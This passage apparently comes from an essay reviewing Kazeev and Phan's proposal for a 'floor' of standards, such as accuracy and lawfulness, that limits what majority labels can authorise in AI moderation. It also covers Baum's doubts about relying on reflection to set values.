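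The floor helps more with misleading claims than with toxicity. If most users label a true report about vote counting "misleading" because they dislike its implications, the report's accuracy is a reason to disregard their labels. But no fact or law settles whether a site should remove "a little lunatic". Kazeev and Phan leave a wide range of legitimate trade-offs above the floor, and most disputes about rudeness fall within that range.

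Someone still has to set the floor, and Kazeev and Phan try to limit that person's discretion by tying each standard to a test that doesn't depend on approval. They would judge accuracy, for example, partly by how well a system's forecasts turn out. These tests can show whether a system meets a standard, but not why these four standards should outrank others, such as loyalty or reverence. Because lawfulness is one of the four, governments also help set the floor. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims, and that a developer who considers such a claim false must then obey or leave the market.

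They defend the floor as what people aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would want to encounter. Measuring this is again a problem, because somebody must decide how people should reflect, for how long, and whether alone or together. Baum doubts that more reflection always gives better answers. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children, which would mean the end of humanity. Baum thinks this view is worse than the one Benatar probably started with, though Benatar would presumably disagree.

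Limits on what a majority can authorise are easier to defend when they are narrow. People who disagree about ridicule can mostly agree that no majority should be able to authorise death threats. Excluding a kind of act is also safer than excluding a kind of person. Baum considers whether violent or antisocial people should lose their standing, and observes that ideas of madness have changed greatly over the centuries. A site that excluded some people's labels might later find that it had excluded the wrong people, who would have had no vote to correct the mistake.
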